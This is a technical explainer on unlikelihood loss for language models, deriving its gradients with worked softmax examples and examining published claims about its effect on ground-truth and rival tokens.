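# Unlikelihood loss: training a language model to lower the probability of chosen tokens

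## Likelihood training and the unlikelihood term

Unlikelihood loss is a term added to the ordinary training loss of a language model. The ordinary loss raises the probability of the token that comes next in the training text, while the added term lowers the probability of tokens that a person or a rule has marked as wrong at that position. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* to reduce repetition in generated text, and it remains in use on other problems. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) derives its gradient for models that solve math problems, and *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) treats it as the natural starting point for moving a model away from flawed reasoning.

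### From logits to probabilities

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The book adds that models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's parameters are numbers, and a model can have from under a billion to many trillions of them. Most are weights, by which the network multiplies its inputs. Training changes the parameters but not the design of the network.

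Given some context, the network produces one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They may be negative or larger than one, so they cannot serve as probabilities as they stand. The softmax converts them in two steps: it raises e to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total. With z_i for the logit of token i,

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

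Jurafsky and Martin work through an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their exponentials are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to about 7.49. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Since the probabilities must sum to one, lowering one of them raises at least one other. Much of the behaviour of unlikelihood loss depends on which tokens gain probability when a penalty lowers the probability of another.

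### The likelihood term

In likelihood training, the correct answer at each position is the token that comes next in the training text. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to a game of Claude Shannon's in which a player guesses a passage piece by piece and is told the right answer after each miss. At every position the model gives its probabilities, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of p*, the probability it gave to the ground-truth token. In the example, the loss is −log 0.44, or about 0.82, if the next token is "all", and about 2.51 if it is "that". The model then predicts the following token with the true text as its context, regardless of what it would have guessed, and training averages the losses over the sequence.

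Gradient descent reduces this average. It computes how the loss would change if each weight grew slightly, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This computation passes through the logits, so a good way to understand any loss of this kind is to work out which logits it raises and which it lowers. The update direction of a logit is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to that logit, so a positive value means the logit rises.

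For the likelihood term the derivation takes one line. From the softmax formula, log p* = z* − log Σ_j exp(z_j), where z* is the logit of the ground-truth token. The first part has derivative 1 for that token's own logit and 0 for every other logit; the second part has derivative p_i for every logit i. The update direction is therefore

- 1 − p* for the ground-truth token,
- −p_i for every other token.

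With "all" as the ground-truth token, the four-word example gives these values:

| Token | Logit | Probability | Update direction | Probability after one full step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all (ground truth) | 1.2 | 0.443 | +0.557 | 0.638 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.328 | −0.328 | 0.195 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.148 | −0.148 | 0.105 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.081 | −0.081 | 0.062 |

The last column shows the probabilities after adding the update direction to each logit once and applying the softmax again. Real training steps are much smaller. They also update weights that all tokens and contexts share, so a real model's logits never move exactly like this, but the direction of the push is right.

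### Harmful and harmless errors

The expression −p_i does not depend on what token i means. Suppose a training text reads "For the headache take two" and continues with "tablets", and the model assigns 0.5 to "tablets", 0.2 to "pills", 0.2 to "bottles" and 0.1 to "spoons". "Pills" would have been fine and "bottles" would have been dangerous advice, but both have the update direction −0.2, so their logits fall by the same amount and the two tokens remain equally probable after the step.

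In *EMO*, Ren, Wu and Zhu (2023) derive the same gradient and object that it lowers the probability of synonyms of the ground-truth token along with all other tokens, as if they were "equally incorrect". Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Diversity or Precision?* by rewriting the likelihood term as a reinforcement learning reward. They find that the ground-truth token earns a reward of 1/p* and every wrong token earns zero. On this reading, likelihood training never penalizes wrong tokens. They lose probability only because softmax probabilities must sum to one, so a gain for the ground-truth token has to be offset by losses elsewhere.

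Likelihood training can eventually separate "pills" from "bottles" by learning how often each follows the context. Suppose that, over many texts with this same context, token i comes next in a fraction q_i of cases. The average update direction for its logit is q_i(1 − p_i) − (1 − q_i)p_i, which simplifies to q_i − p_i. If "pills" follows 30 percent of the time, its probability rises from 0.2 towards 0.3, and if "bottles" never follows, its logit keeps falling. But a long context rarely recurs exactly, so the model has to infer these frequencies from similar contexts. Ren and colleagues argue that likelihood training needs enormous amounts of high-quality text to make up for its failure to discourage bad tokens directly. Likelihood training also teaches the harmful continuation if the corpus contains it.

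### The unlikelihood term

The remedy of Welleck and colleagues is to name the bad tokens. A negative candidate is a token marked for a lower probability at one position, and the set C of negative candidates may differ from one position to the next. Their combined loss at a position is

−log p* − α Σ_{c in C} log(1 − p_c),

where p_c is the probability of candidate c. The first part is the likelihood term. The sum, with its minus sign, is the unlikelihood term, and alpha is its weight, which the user has to choose. With alpha at zero, or with no candidates, ordinary training is all that remains.

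The form of the penalty is less arbitrary than it may look. If p_c is the probability that the next token is c, then 1 − p_c is the probability that it is anything else, and −log(1 − p_c) is simply the likelihood loss for the statement "the next token is not c". One can see the effect by marking "bottles" as the only negative candidate in the headache example and comparing three possible models, all of which give "tablets" the same probability:

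| Model | tablets | pills | bottles | spoons | Likelihood term | Unlikelihood term | Combined loss, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.010 | 0.703 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.916 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.494 | 1.187 |

The likelihood term is the same for all three because it depends only on p*. The combined loss ranks them in the same order a doctor would.

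The penalty grows slowly at first and then very fast:

| Probability p of the token | −log(1 − p), if it is a negative candidate | −log p, if it is the ground-truth token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 4.605 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 2.303 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | 4.605 | 0.010 |

The unlikelihood term is close to zero for a candidate that the model already considers improbable, so one can list a great many of them. As a candidate's probability approaches 1, the term grows without limit. *Negative Self-Distillation* identifies this as one of two critical problems with the loss, the other being how to tell which tokens are real flaws. Penalizing a token that the model is rightly confident about, such as a comma or a space, makes the loss explode and damages basic knowledge of the language. In that setting, the negative candidates would be the tokens that a deliberately flawed "teacher"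 model finds probable, and these would include correctly placed commas.

The danger is smaller when each position has a ground-truth token and the candidate set excludes it. The product of the factors (1 − p_c) is at least one minus the sum of the p_c, which is at least p* because p* and the candidates' probabilities sum to at most one. Taking negative logarithms shows that the unlikelihood term never exceeds the likelihood term at the same position, however many candidates it covers. With alpha at 1, the combined loss is therefore at most twice the ordinary one. This bound fails if the candidate set includes the ground-truth token or if the likelihood term is dropped.

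### The first candidates: tokens already in the context

The formula leaves open which tokens to penalise. The first answer of Welleck and colleagues was every token that has already occurred in the context, except the ground-truth token:

C_t = {x_1, …, x_(t−1)} without x_t.

In the text "the cat sat on the mat", the candidates at the position of "mat" are "the", "cat", "sat" and "on"; "the" occurs twice but counts once, because C_t is a set. C_t also excludes the actual next token, so if the text had continued with "cat" instead of "mat", "cat" would not be a candidate. Without this exclusion, the likelihood term would raise the same logit that the unlikelihood term lowers, and the model would learn to avoid repetitions that are common in good writing.

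Using the earlier tokens in the context as negative candidates requires no human labels. It also addresses two faults at once, because it lowers the probability of both wrong repeats and very frequent words, which appear in almost any context and so are on almost every list of candidates. But the method is crude. The training sequences in the original experiments were 1,536 tokens long, so a position near the end could have hundreds of candidates, most of them unobjectionable words that just didn't come next.

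Repetition was the first target because it was obvious and easy to count. Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer Transformer, the usual network design for language models, on over 100 million words of Wikipedia articles. They then had it continue passages using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. On average, 43 percent of the n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5 percent in human text. One continuation of a sentence about song lyrics listed a few languages, then repeated "Portuguese" until the end. GPT-2, then a leading model, had the same problem.

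The model also repeated too much when predicting single tokens in human-written text, where its own earlier output could not affect the prediction. Its most probable token had already appeared in the previous 128 words in 62 percent of cases, compared with 49 percent for the true next token. Its predictions also used fewer distinct tokens, 11,600 compared with 18,900 in the real text.

Welleck and colleagues argue that the likelihood objective is a primary cause of degeneration, because degeneration eases when they change the objective. That evidence is suggestive, but changing the objective could help even if the original objective wasn't the cause. Part of the gap between 62 and 49 percent would also exist in a perfect model. If people write "the" 30 percent of the time after some context and otherwise choose among hundreds of rarer words, the most probable token there is always "the".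 Top predictions therefore overrepresent common words, which are usually repeats. The 43 percent is harder to explain this way, since nobody would accept such text from a writer.

Sampling, which draws the next token at random according to its probability, also breaks many repetitive loops. Jurafsky and Martin note that greedy decoding produces generic and often quite repetitive text, and that people in practice use sampling, usually with some adjustment. Nguyen (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation*, argues that if sampling and a new training loss performed equally well, sampling would be the better choice because it requires less computation in training. Welleck and colleagues argue, however, that sampling leaves the model's faulty probabilities unchanged and helps little in tasks such as machine translation, which favour the most probable output.

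Token-level unlikelihood training penalises candidate tokens at positions in the training text. Sequence-level training instead has the model generate continuations during training and penalises tokens in those.

### The sign convention

Published gradients for this loss differ in sign because some papers give the update direction and others give the derivative of the loss. Welleck and colleagues give the update direction, which they call the "(negative) gradient". For the likelihood term it is x* − p, where x* is a list with a 1 for the ground-truth token and a 0 for all others, and p is the list of probabilities. Ren and colleagues give the derivative of the loss, so their entries are p* − 1 for the ground-truth token and p_i for each other token. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* also gives the derivative for the unlikelihood term, which is +p_neg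 for the negative candidate's own logit. Gradient descent subtracts that value, so the update direction is −p_neg and the logit falls. All signs from here on are for the update direction, so positive values raise a logit and negative values lower it. Automatic differentiation software returns the derivative of the loss, which has the opposite sign.

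## The gradient with one negative candidate

When a position has a single negative candidate, the combined loss is −log p* − α log(1 − p_neg). The likelihood term contributes 1 − p* to the update of the ground-truth token's logit and −p_i to the update of every other token's logit, including the candidate's. The unlikelihood term lowers the candidate's logit and raises the logit of every other token, correct or not.

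### Deriving the update direction

The unlikelihood term, −log(1 − p_neg), depends on the logits only through p_neg. By the chain rule, its derivative with respect to any logit is its derivative with respect to p_neg times the derivative of p_neg with respect to that logit.

The derivative with respect to p_neg is 1/(1 − p_neg). For the remaining factor, log p_neg behaves just as log p* did: its derivative is 1 − p_neg for the candidate's own logit and −p_i for the logit of any other token i. Multiplying by p_neg turns the derivative of log p_neg into the derivative of p_neg itself:

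- p_neg(1 − p_neg) with respect to the candidate's own logit,
- −p_neg p_i with respect to the logit of any other token i.

Multiplying these by 1/(1 − p_neg) and reversing the sign gives the update direction of the unlikelihood term:

- −p_neg for the candidate,
- +p_i · p_neg/(1 − p_neg) for every other token i.

The factor 1 − p_neg cancels for the candidate but stays in the denominator for the other tokens, where the fraction p_neg/(1 − p_neg) is the candidate's odds. For example, a probability of 0.6 means odds of 1.5.

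Adding alpha times this to the likelihood update gives the combined loss's update direction:

- 1 − p* + α p* · p_neg/(1 − p_neg) for the ground-truth token,
- −(1 + α) p_neg for the candidate,
- −p_i + α p_i · p_neg/(1 − p_neg) for every other token i.

Welleck and colleagues write all three cases in one line as x* − m⊙p. Here x* and p are the same lists as in the likelihood update, x* − p, and the sign ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The multiplier m is

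- 1 + α for the candidate,
- 1 − α p_neg/(1 − p_neg) for every other token, including the ground-truth token.

### Ground-truth token, candidate and other tokens

The update raises the ground-truth token's logit unless p* is 1, when the update is zero. It is the sum of the likelihood term's 1 − p* and an amount from the penalty on the candidate. Neither is ever negative, so the penalty never weakens the upward push. Tuan and Wang (2024), in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, derive the same expression while comparing several losses that combine a reward with a penalty, and they agree that it is never negative.

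Gradient descent always lowers the candidate's logit. The likelihood term contributes p_neg to the logit's gradient, as it would for any wrong token, and the unlikelihood term adds α p_neg. With α = 1, the gradient is twice what likelihood training alone gives. It shrinks as p_neg approaches zero.

For the other tokens the two terms disagree. The likelihood term lowers their logits and the unlikelihood term raises them, both in proportion to p_i, so the winner depends only on alpha and the candidate's odds. The terms balance when α p_neg/(1 − p_neg) = 1, that is, when

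p_neg = 1/(1 + α).

When the negative candidate's probability is below 1/(1 + alpha), the logits of tokens other than the candidate and the ground-truth token fall, and when it is above, they rise. With alpha at 1, this threshold is 0.5. At the threshold, m is zero for every token except the candidate, so the update is +1 for the ground-truth token, −1 for the candidate, and zero for the rest.

The logit updates at a position always sum to zero. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so the loss doesn't change either, and its gradient has no component in that direction. For the likelihood term, the sum is 1 minus the sum of all the probabilities, which is zero. For the unlikelihood term, the candidate's logit falls by p_neg, and the other logits rise by p_neg in total because their probabilities add up to 1 − p_neg. The zero sum is a quick way to check a gradient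 calculated by hand.

### A worked example

Suppose that in the headache text, with "tablets" still the ground-truth token and "bottles" the negative candidate, the model is now badly wrong and gives "tablets" a probability of 0.2, "bottles" 0.6, "pills" 0.15 and "spoons" 0.05. The odds of "bottles" are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. With alpha at 1, the multiplier m is therefore 2 for "bottles" and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 for every other token.

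| Token | Probability | Likelihood term | Unlikelihood term | Combined, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tablets (ground truth) | 0.20 | +0.800 | +0.300 | +1.100 |
| bottles (candidate) | 0.60 | −0.600 | −0.600 | −1.200 |
| pills | 0.15 | −0.150 | +0.225 | +0.075 |
| spoons | 0.05 | −0.050 | +0.075 | +0.025 |

Adding each column of updates to the logits once, and applying the softmax again, gives these probabilities:

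| Token | Before | Likelihood term only | Unlikelihood term only | Combined, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tablets (ground truth) | 0.20 | 0.468 | 0.321 | 0.604 |
| bottles (candidate) | 0.60 | 0.346 | 0.392 | 0.182 |
| pills | 0.15 | 0.136 | 0.223 | 0.163 |
| spoons | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.064 | 0.052 |

The combined loss lowers the probability of the dangerous answer, "bottles", from 0.60 to 0.18, compared with 0.35 under the likelihood term alone. It also raises the probability of the correct answer more than the likelihood term alone does. But it raises the logit of "spoons", a nonsense answer, as well. Because p_neg is above the crossing at 0.5, the penalty on "bottles" raises the logit of every other wrong token by more than the likelihood term lowers it.

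### Where the probability goes

In the unlikelihood column, the three non-candidates rise by 0.300, 0.225 and 0.075, each 1.5 times the token's current probability. The formula for this column contains neither p* nor x*, so the column would be the same if the training text had continued with "spoons" instead of "tablets". "Tablets" receives the largest rise only because the model already gave it the highest probability of the three.

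The update is easier to read in terms of r_i, the probabilities we get by removing the candidate from the model's distribution and rescaling the rest to sum to one. In the example, r_i is 0.5 for "tablets", 0.375 for "pills" and 0.125 for "spoons", and it is 0 for the candidate, "bottles". Since r_i = p_i/(1 − p_neg) for the non-candidates, the update direction of the unlikelihood term is r_i − p_i for every token. For "tablets" it is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and for "bottles" it is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6.

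The likelihood update has the same form, x*_i − p_i, and pulls the model towards the token that actually came next. The unlikelihood term pulls it towards its current distribution with the candidate removed and the other probabilities rescaled to sum to one. This term marks the candidate as wrong but doesn't identify the correct token, so the model's current probabilities determine how the update affects the other tokens.

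Researchers have found this pattern for other penalties too. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that under negative updates in reinforcement learning, each alternative's logit rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable alternative gains most. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes the same redistribution as part of a "squeezing effect" and predicts that it will make a model's distribution more sharply peaked. The effect is mild in the worked example, where "pills" starts out three times as probable as "spoons" and is about three and a half times as probable after one step on the unlikelihood term alone. The ratio grows because the larger non-candidate logits rise faster, whereas equal rises would leave it unchanged.

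Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, object that unlikelihood training unintentionally promotes irrelevant tokens, meaning all those that are neither correct nor penalised, and that some of these may then appear as new repetitions. Their gradient analysis supports the objection for the unlikelihood term alone. In the combined loss, the likelihood term pushes the same logits down, and its effect is larger whenever p_neg is below 1/(1 + α). At α = 1, the irrelevant tokens' logits therefore rise only where the model gives the negative candidate more than half of the probability.

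The penalty reinforces the model's existing preferences among the remaining tokens. This does little harm when those preferences are sound, as when a good answer like "pills" gains probability, but it causes problems when the most probable remaining token is also wrong.

### When a rival takes the gain

A token's logit can rise while its probability falls, because the softmax normalizes over all the logits. Since log p_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j), a small step changes log p_i by the change in z_i minus the probability-weighted average change over all logits. The token's probability therefore rises only if the change in z_i is greater than this average.

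The rule also applies in ordinary training, as "pills" shows. The likelihood term lowers its logit, but the weighted average falls further because "bottles", which carries most of the weight, drops so much. With a step one tenth as large as the one in the table, the likelihood term alone raises the probability of "pills" from 0.1500 to 0.1509. With the full step, the probability ends up below 0.1500.

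The same rule can work against the ground truth. Suppose the model gives "tablets" 0.01, "bottles" 0.4 and "spoons" 0.59, and the only negative candidate is "bottles". "Spoons" is a wrong rival that nobody has marked. The candidate's odds are 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, and the unlikelihood term changes the logits as follows:

- "tablets" rises by 0.01 × 2/3 = 0.007,
- "bottles" falls by 0.400,
- "spoons" rises by 0.59 × 2/3 = 0.393.

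The weighted average is 0.01 × 0.007 − 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.59 × 0.393, or about 0.072. The ground-truth token's rise of 0.007 falls short of that, so its probability goes down although its logit goes up. Nearly all the benefit of penalising "bottles" has gone to "spoons". One full step gives:

| Token | Before | Likelihood term only | Unlikelihood term only | Combined, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tablets (ground truth) | 0.01 | 0.043 | 0.009 | 0.039 |
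| bottles (candidate) | 0.40 | 0.431 | 0.233 | 0.260 |
| spoons (unmarked rival) | 0.59 | 0.526 | 0.759 | 0.701 |

With alpha at 1, the likelihood term easily outweighs the penalty's effect on the ground-truth token, whose probability still nearly quadruples, though it rises slightly less than it would have without the penalty. The rival token's probability rises to 0.70, whereas the likelihood term alone would have reduced it.

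A larger alpha makes this worse. The likelihood term alone raises the logit of "tablets" by 0.99 and changes the weighted average by −0.498, a difference of 1.488. The unlikelihood term reduces this difference by 0.0655 per unit of alpha. For small steps, the combined loss therefore lowers the ground truth's probability only when alpha is above 1.488/0.0655, or about 23.

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, give a general version of the condition. They study on-policy distillation, in which a "student" model generates text and a stronger "teacher" model scores each token of it. When the student gave a token more probability than the teacher does, the update lowers that token, and it pushes the logits in the same proportions as the unlikelihood term. Only the overall strength differs. Write S for the sum of the squares of all the probabilities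 at the position. Their result, in the terms used here, is that a non-candidate loses probability if

p_i < S − p_neg,

and gains if it is above this value, which they call the watershed. In the example S is about 0.508, so the watershed is at 0.108, with "tablets" below it and "spoons" above. They checked their predictions in a simulation with 100 tokens and random logits, and the measured changes agreed closely.

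Their analysis has two practical consequences. Both follow from the fact that S can never exceed the largest single probability. If the candidate is the model's most probable token, the watershed is at or below zero and every other token gains probability, as in the first worked example. If another token is the most probable, that token is certain to gain, whatever it is. It is therefore worth checking which token is most probable before penalising a different one.

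How large must alpha be before a single candidate can drag the ground truth down? Putting the two terms together, p* falls for small steps only if

α · p_neg/(1 − p_neg) · (S − p_neg − p*) > 1 − 2p* + S.

The combined loss can most easily lower the ground truth's probability when p* is close to zero and one other token has all the probability not on the negative candidate. The condition then becomes α > 2(1 − p_neg + p_neg²)/(p_neg(1 − 2p_neg)), for p_neg below one half. The right-hand side reaches its minimum of roughly 12.9 when p_neg is about 0.27. So if alpha is below about 12.9, no distribution allows the combined loss to lower the ground truth's probability to first order. This result applies only to the case of one candidate, and it assumes that the logits at one position can change independently of those at other positions, whereas in a real model the positions share weights.

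### Why a huge multiplier does not mean a huge gradient

As p_neg approaches 1, the odds p_neg/(1 − p_neg) grow without limit, and so does the size of m for every token except the candidate. Several papers conclude from this that the gradient explodes. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* considers a wrong token with probability 0.99, for which the odds are 99, and argues that the gradient on all the other logits becomes about 100 times larger than in standard training. According to the paper, such gradients at α = 1 would overwrite what the model had learned or make training diverge, so it recommends a very small α, such as 0.0001. Tuan and Wang also write that the gradient for the ground-truth token "explodes".

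However, the odds multiply p_i, which must be close to 0 when p_neg is close to 1 because the probabilities sum to 1.

| p_neg | Odds | Probability of all non-candidates together | Total rise of their logits, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The last column is the product of the two before it and equals p_neg. The candidate's logit falls by the same amount, so the absolute values of the unlikelihood term's updates sum to 2α p_neg, which is at most 2α. The same sum for the likelihood term is 2(1 − p*). Since p_neg is at most 1 − p*, the combined total is at most (1 + α) times the total from ordinary training at the same position. In the first worked example, the total is 1.6 for the likelihood term and 2.4 for the combined loss, within the limit of 3.2.

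The factor of 100 is correct as a ratio. If the candidate has probability 0.99 and some other token has 0.005, the likelihood term lowers the other token's logit by 0.005 and the unlikelihood term raises it by 0.495. But 0.495 is not unusually large, since the likelihood term pushes the ground-truth logit harder than that whenever p* is below one half. The loss grows without limit as p_neg approaches 1, but its gradient with respect to the logits stays bounded.

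A very small alpha may still have been sensible in the mathematics experiments, for a different reason. The experiments penalized every token of 50,000 incorrect solutions, and most steps in a wrong solution are ordinary words and valid algebra. A small alpha limits the damage from penalizing so many tokens that were not errors. The explosion argument does not justify a very small alpha when the candidates are few and well chosen.

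The unlikelihood term lowers p_neg slowly when p_neg is close to 1. With alpha at 1, the formulas of Zhang and colleagues, applied to this loss, give an initial rate of decrease per unit of step size between p_neg²(1 − p_neg) and twice that value. This is between 0.010 and 0.020 at p_neg = 0.99, compared with between 0.15 and 0.30 at two thirds. A candidate at 0.01 also barely moves, which is harmless. If the vocabulary has only one other token, a full unit step against a candidate at 0.99 leaves it at 0.93.

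### The objection that training lowers the ground truth

Lin, Han and Joty (2021) raise a more serious objection in *Straight to the Gradient*, claiming that when p_neg is above 1/(1 + α), unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the ground-truth token. If so, the loss would make the model's predictions worse at the positions where they are most wrong.

Their argument begins from the same gradient. For the ground-truth token, the derivative of the loss is m p* − 1. When p_neg is above 1/(1 + α), m is negative, so the size of this derivative is 1 + |m| p*, which grows with p*. They reason that the size of the gradient shrinks towards zero as training proceeds, so training will reduce p*. In their appendix, they take α = 1 and p_neg above 0.5, quote Welleck and colleagues' statement that the ground-truth token's probability increases, and conclude that the model will decrease p* instead.

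The algebra is correct, but the argument treats the size of the gradient as if it were the loss. Gradient descent moves each logit against the derivative of the loss. For the ground-truth logit, that derivative is −(1 + |m| p*), which is negative, so the logit goes up, and a larger |m| raises it faster. The procedure does not minimize the size of the gradient. Gradients do become small near a minimum, but as a result of reaching it. They are also small near a maximum, so when descent starts there, the gradient grows at first while the loss falls.

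In practice, the gradient norm does not always keep falling during training, either. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) shows a language model with 120 million parameters whose gradient norm more than doubled near the end of training. The increase came from an interaction between weight decay, normalization layers and the learning rate schedule. This result concerns the gradient with respect to the weights, so it has no direct bearing on unlikelihood loss.

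Even if the premise is true, the conclusion does not follow. While m is negative, the size of the gradient is 1 + |m| p*, which falls only to 1 as p* goes to zero, so lowering p* cannot bring the loss near a minimum. The only way to bring the gradient near zero is to lower p_neg until m turns positive and then raise p* towards 1, which is what descent on the loss does. In the first worked example, p_neg starts at 0.6 and α is 1, so m starts negative, which is the case the objection covers. One full step raises p* from 0.20 to 0.60, and the size of the ground-truth derivative falls from 1.10 to 0.53. The appendix's reasoning holds p_neg fixed while p* varies, but training changes both.

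A token's logit can rise while its probability falls, so the claim about p* needs a separate check. In the appendix's case, where α = 1 and p_neg is above 0.5, only the most probable token's logit falls, and the others rise by the same total. The average change, weighted by probability, is therefore negative, so the ground-truth token, whose logit rises, also gains probability. Outside that case, the bound of 12.9 on α applies, and Lin and colleagues tried only 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. At a very large α, the ground truth can lose probability to an unmarked rival, as in the "spoons" example, because the penalty redistributes probability in proportion to what each token already has.

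Their experiments show that unlikelihood training can lower the probability of correct tokens. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, perplexity on unseen text was 13.2 with ordinary training and 16.1 with unlikelihood training at α = 1. The geometric mean probability of the true next token was therefore about 0.076 with ordinary training and 0.062 with unlikelihood training. But those runs penalised every earlier token in the context, so a typical position had many candidates, and the gradient for one candidate cannot account for the difference.

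## The gradient with several negative candidates

In token-level training, most positions have more than one negative candidate. The penalty on each candidate lowers its logit and raises all the others, including those of the other negative candidates. The penalty on a high-probability candidate can therefore raise the logit of a less probable one, even though the loss penalises both.

### Adding up the penalties

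The unlikelihood term is a sum over candidates, so its update direction is the sum of the single-candidate updates. Write o_c for the odds of candidate c, p_c/(1 − p_c). Candidate c receives −p_c from the likelihood term, −α p_c from its own penalty, and +α p_c o_c' from the penalty on each other candidate c'. The update direction of the combined loss is therefore

- 1 − p* + α p* Σ o_c for the ground-truth token, summing over all candidates,
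- −p_c(1 + α − α Σ o_c') for candidate c, summing over the other candidates only,
- −p_i(1 − α Σ o_c) for every other token i, summing over all candidates.

With a single candidate the sum in the second line is empty, which leaves the earlier result, −(1 + α)p_neg. With several, the logit of candidate c rises when

Σ o_c' > (1 + α)/α.

At α = 1 the right-hand side is 2. One other candidate is enough to exceed it if its probability is above two thirds.

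Take the headache text again, with "tablets" as the ground-truth token, and this time mark both "bottles" and "spoons" as negative candidates. The model gives "bottles" 0.7, "spoons" 0.1, "tablets" 0.15 and "pills" 0.05. The odds are 2.333 for "bottles" and 0.111 for "spoons". With α = 1:

| Token | Probability | Likelihood term | Penalty on "bottles" | Penalty on "spoons" | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
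| tablets (ground truth) | 0.15 | +0.850 | +0.350 | +0.017 | +1.217 |
| bottles (candidate) | 0.70 | −0.700 | −0.700 | +0.078 | −1.322 |
| spoons (candidate) | 0.10 | −0.100 | +0.233 | −0.100 | +0.033 |
| pills | 0.05 | −0.050 | +0.117 | +0.006 | +0.072 |

The logit of "spoons" goes up, although the likelihood term and the penalty on "spoons" both push it down. The penalty on "bottles" raises it by pulling the model towards its own distribution with "bottles" removed and the rest rescaled. That distribution gives "tablets" 0.5, "spoons" 0.333 and "pills" 0.167, and it still includes "spoons" even though "spoons" is also a negative candidate.

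A real model would not reproduce a movement as small as +0.033 exactly, because it computes its logits from a hidden vector with far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that a gradient step through such an output layer generally cannot match the logit gradient.

### When the sign reverses

The logit of the strongest candidate, whose probability is p_max, always falls. The other candidates' probabilities add up to at most 1 − p_max, and none of them exceeds p_max, so each has odds of at most p_c'/(1 − p_max). Their odds therefore sum to at most 1, which is below the threshold (1 + α)/α for any α.

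For a weaker candidate, the sum includes the strongest one. The same argument shows that the sum is less than 1/(1 − p_max), so a reversal is possible only if p_max is above 1/(1 + α). With one candidate, the logits of unmarked tokens begin to rise at this same value. Every weaker candidate is certain to reverse once p_max is above (1 + α)/(1 + 2α). With α = 1, nothing reverses while p_max is at or below 0.5, and every weaker candidate reverses when it is above two thirds. Between those values, the outcome depends on the other candidates. If the strongest candidate has probability 0.6, its odds are 1.5, and a weak candidate rises only if the remaining candidates contribute odds of more than 0.5.

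The reversal occurs only when the model is confidently wrong and there is a second negative candidate at the same position. Welleck and colleagues' sequence-level penalty on repeated n-grams has at most one candidate per position, so it cannot cause a reversal.

If α is at most 1, every step raises the ground truth's probability relative to each candidate's, even when the candidate's own logit rises. Since p_c and p_c' add up to at most 1, p_c is at most 1 − p_c', and so p_c o_c' is at most p_c'. The rise in a candidate's logit is therefore less than α times the total probability of the other candidates, which is at most α(1 − p*). The ground-truth logit rises by at least 1 − p*, so it rises more than any candidate's logit, and the ratio of two softmax probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits.

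A larger α removes this guarantee. Suppose "bottles" has probability 0.9, "spoons" 0.09 and "tablets" 0.01, with α = 5. The logit of "spoons" rises by 0.09 × (5 × 9 − 6) = 3.51 and that of "tablets" by only about 1.44, so the penalty moves the model from one wrong answer towards the other.

### A rising logit and a rising probability

In the first example, one full step raises the probability of "spoons" from 0.100 to 0.122. The reversed sign accounts for only part of this increase. The likelihood term alone lowers the logit of "spoons" by 0.1, but its probability still rises to 0.108 because the logit of "bottles" falls much further.

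As in the single-candidate case, we can separate the two effects by comparing the logit change with the probability-weighted average change. Under the likelihood term, the average is −0.375 and the change for "spoons" is −0.100, which is 0.275 above the average. Under the combined loss, the average is −0.736 and "spoons" is 0.769 above it. "Spoons" would therefore have gained probability under ordinary training too, and the penalties speed up that gain.

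The gain does not last. After the step, "bottles" has a probability of 0.22 and odds of 0.28, far below the odds of 2 needed for a reversal. A second full step lowers the probability of "spoons" to 0.068, less than it started with. The minimum of the loss is still where every candidate has probability zero and the ground truth has probability one.

### Two published accounts

The gradient analysis in the main text of Welleck and colleagues covers a single candidate, and so does the one by Lin and colleagues. For several candidates, the appendix of Welleck and colleagues rewrites the combined loss as an average of single-candidate losses:

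(1/n) Σ_c [−log p* − α_c log(1 − p_c)], with α_c = αn,

where n is the number of candidates. The larger weight compensates for the division by n, so the rewriting is exact. The appendix then states that the gradient "takes the same form" as before, with α_c in place of α. A reader could easily conclude that every candidate's multiplier is now 1 + α_c, which would mean that every candidate's logit falls.

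That is true of each loss inside the average, but only for the one candidate it penalises. In the example n is 2, so α_c is 2:

| Token | Loss penalising "bottles" | Loss penalising "spoons" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| tablets | +1.550 | +0.883 | +1.217 |
| bottles | −2.100 | −0.544 | −1.322 |
| spoons | +0.367 | −0.300 | +0.033 |
| pills | +0.183 | −0.039 | +0.072 |

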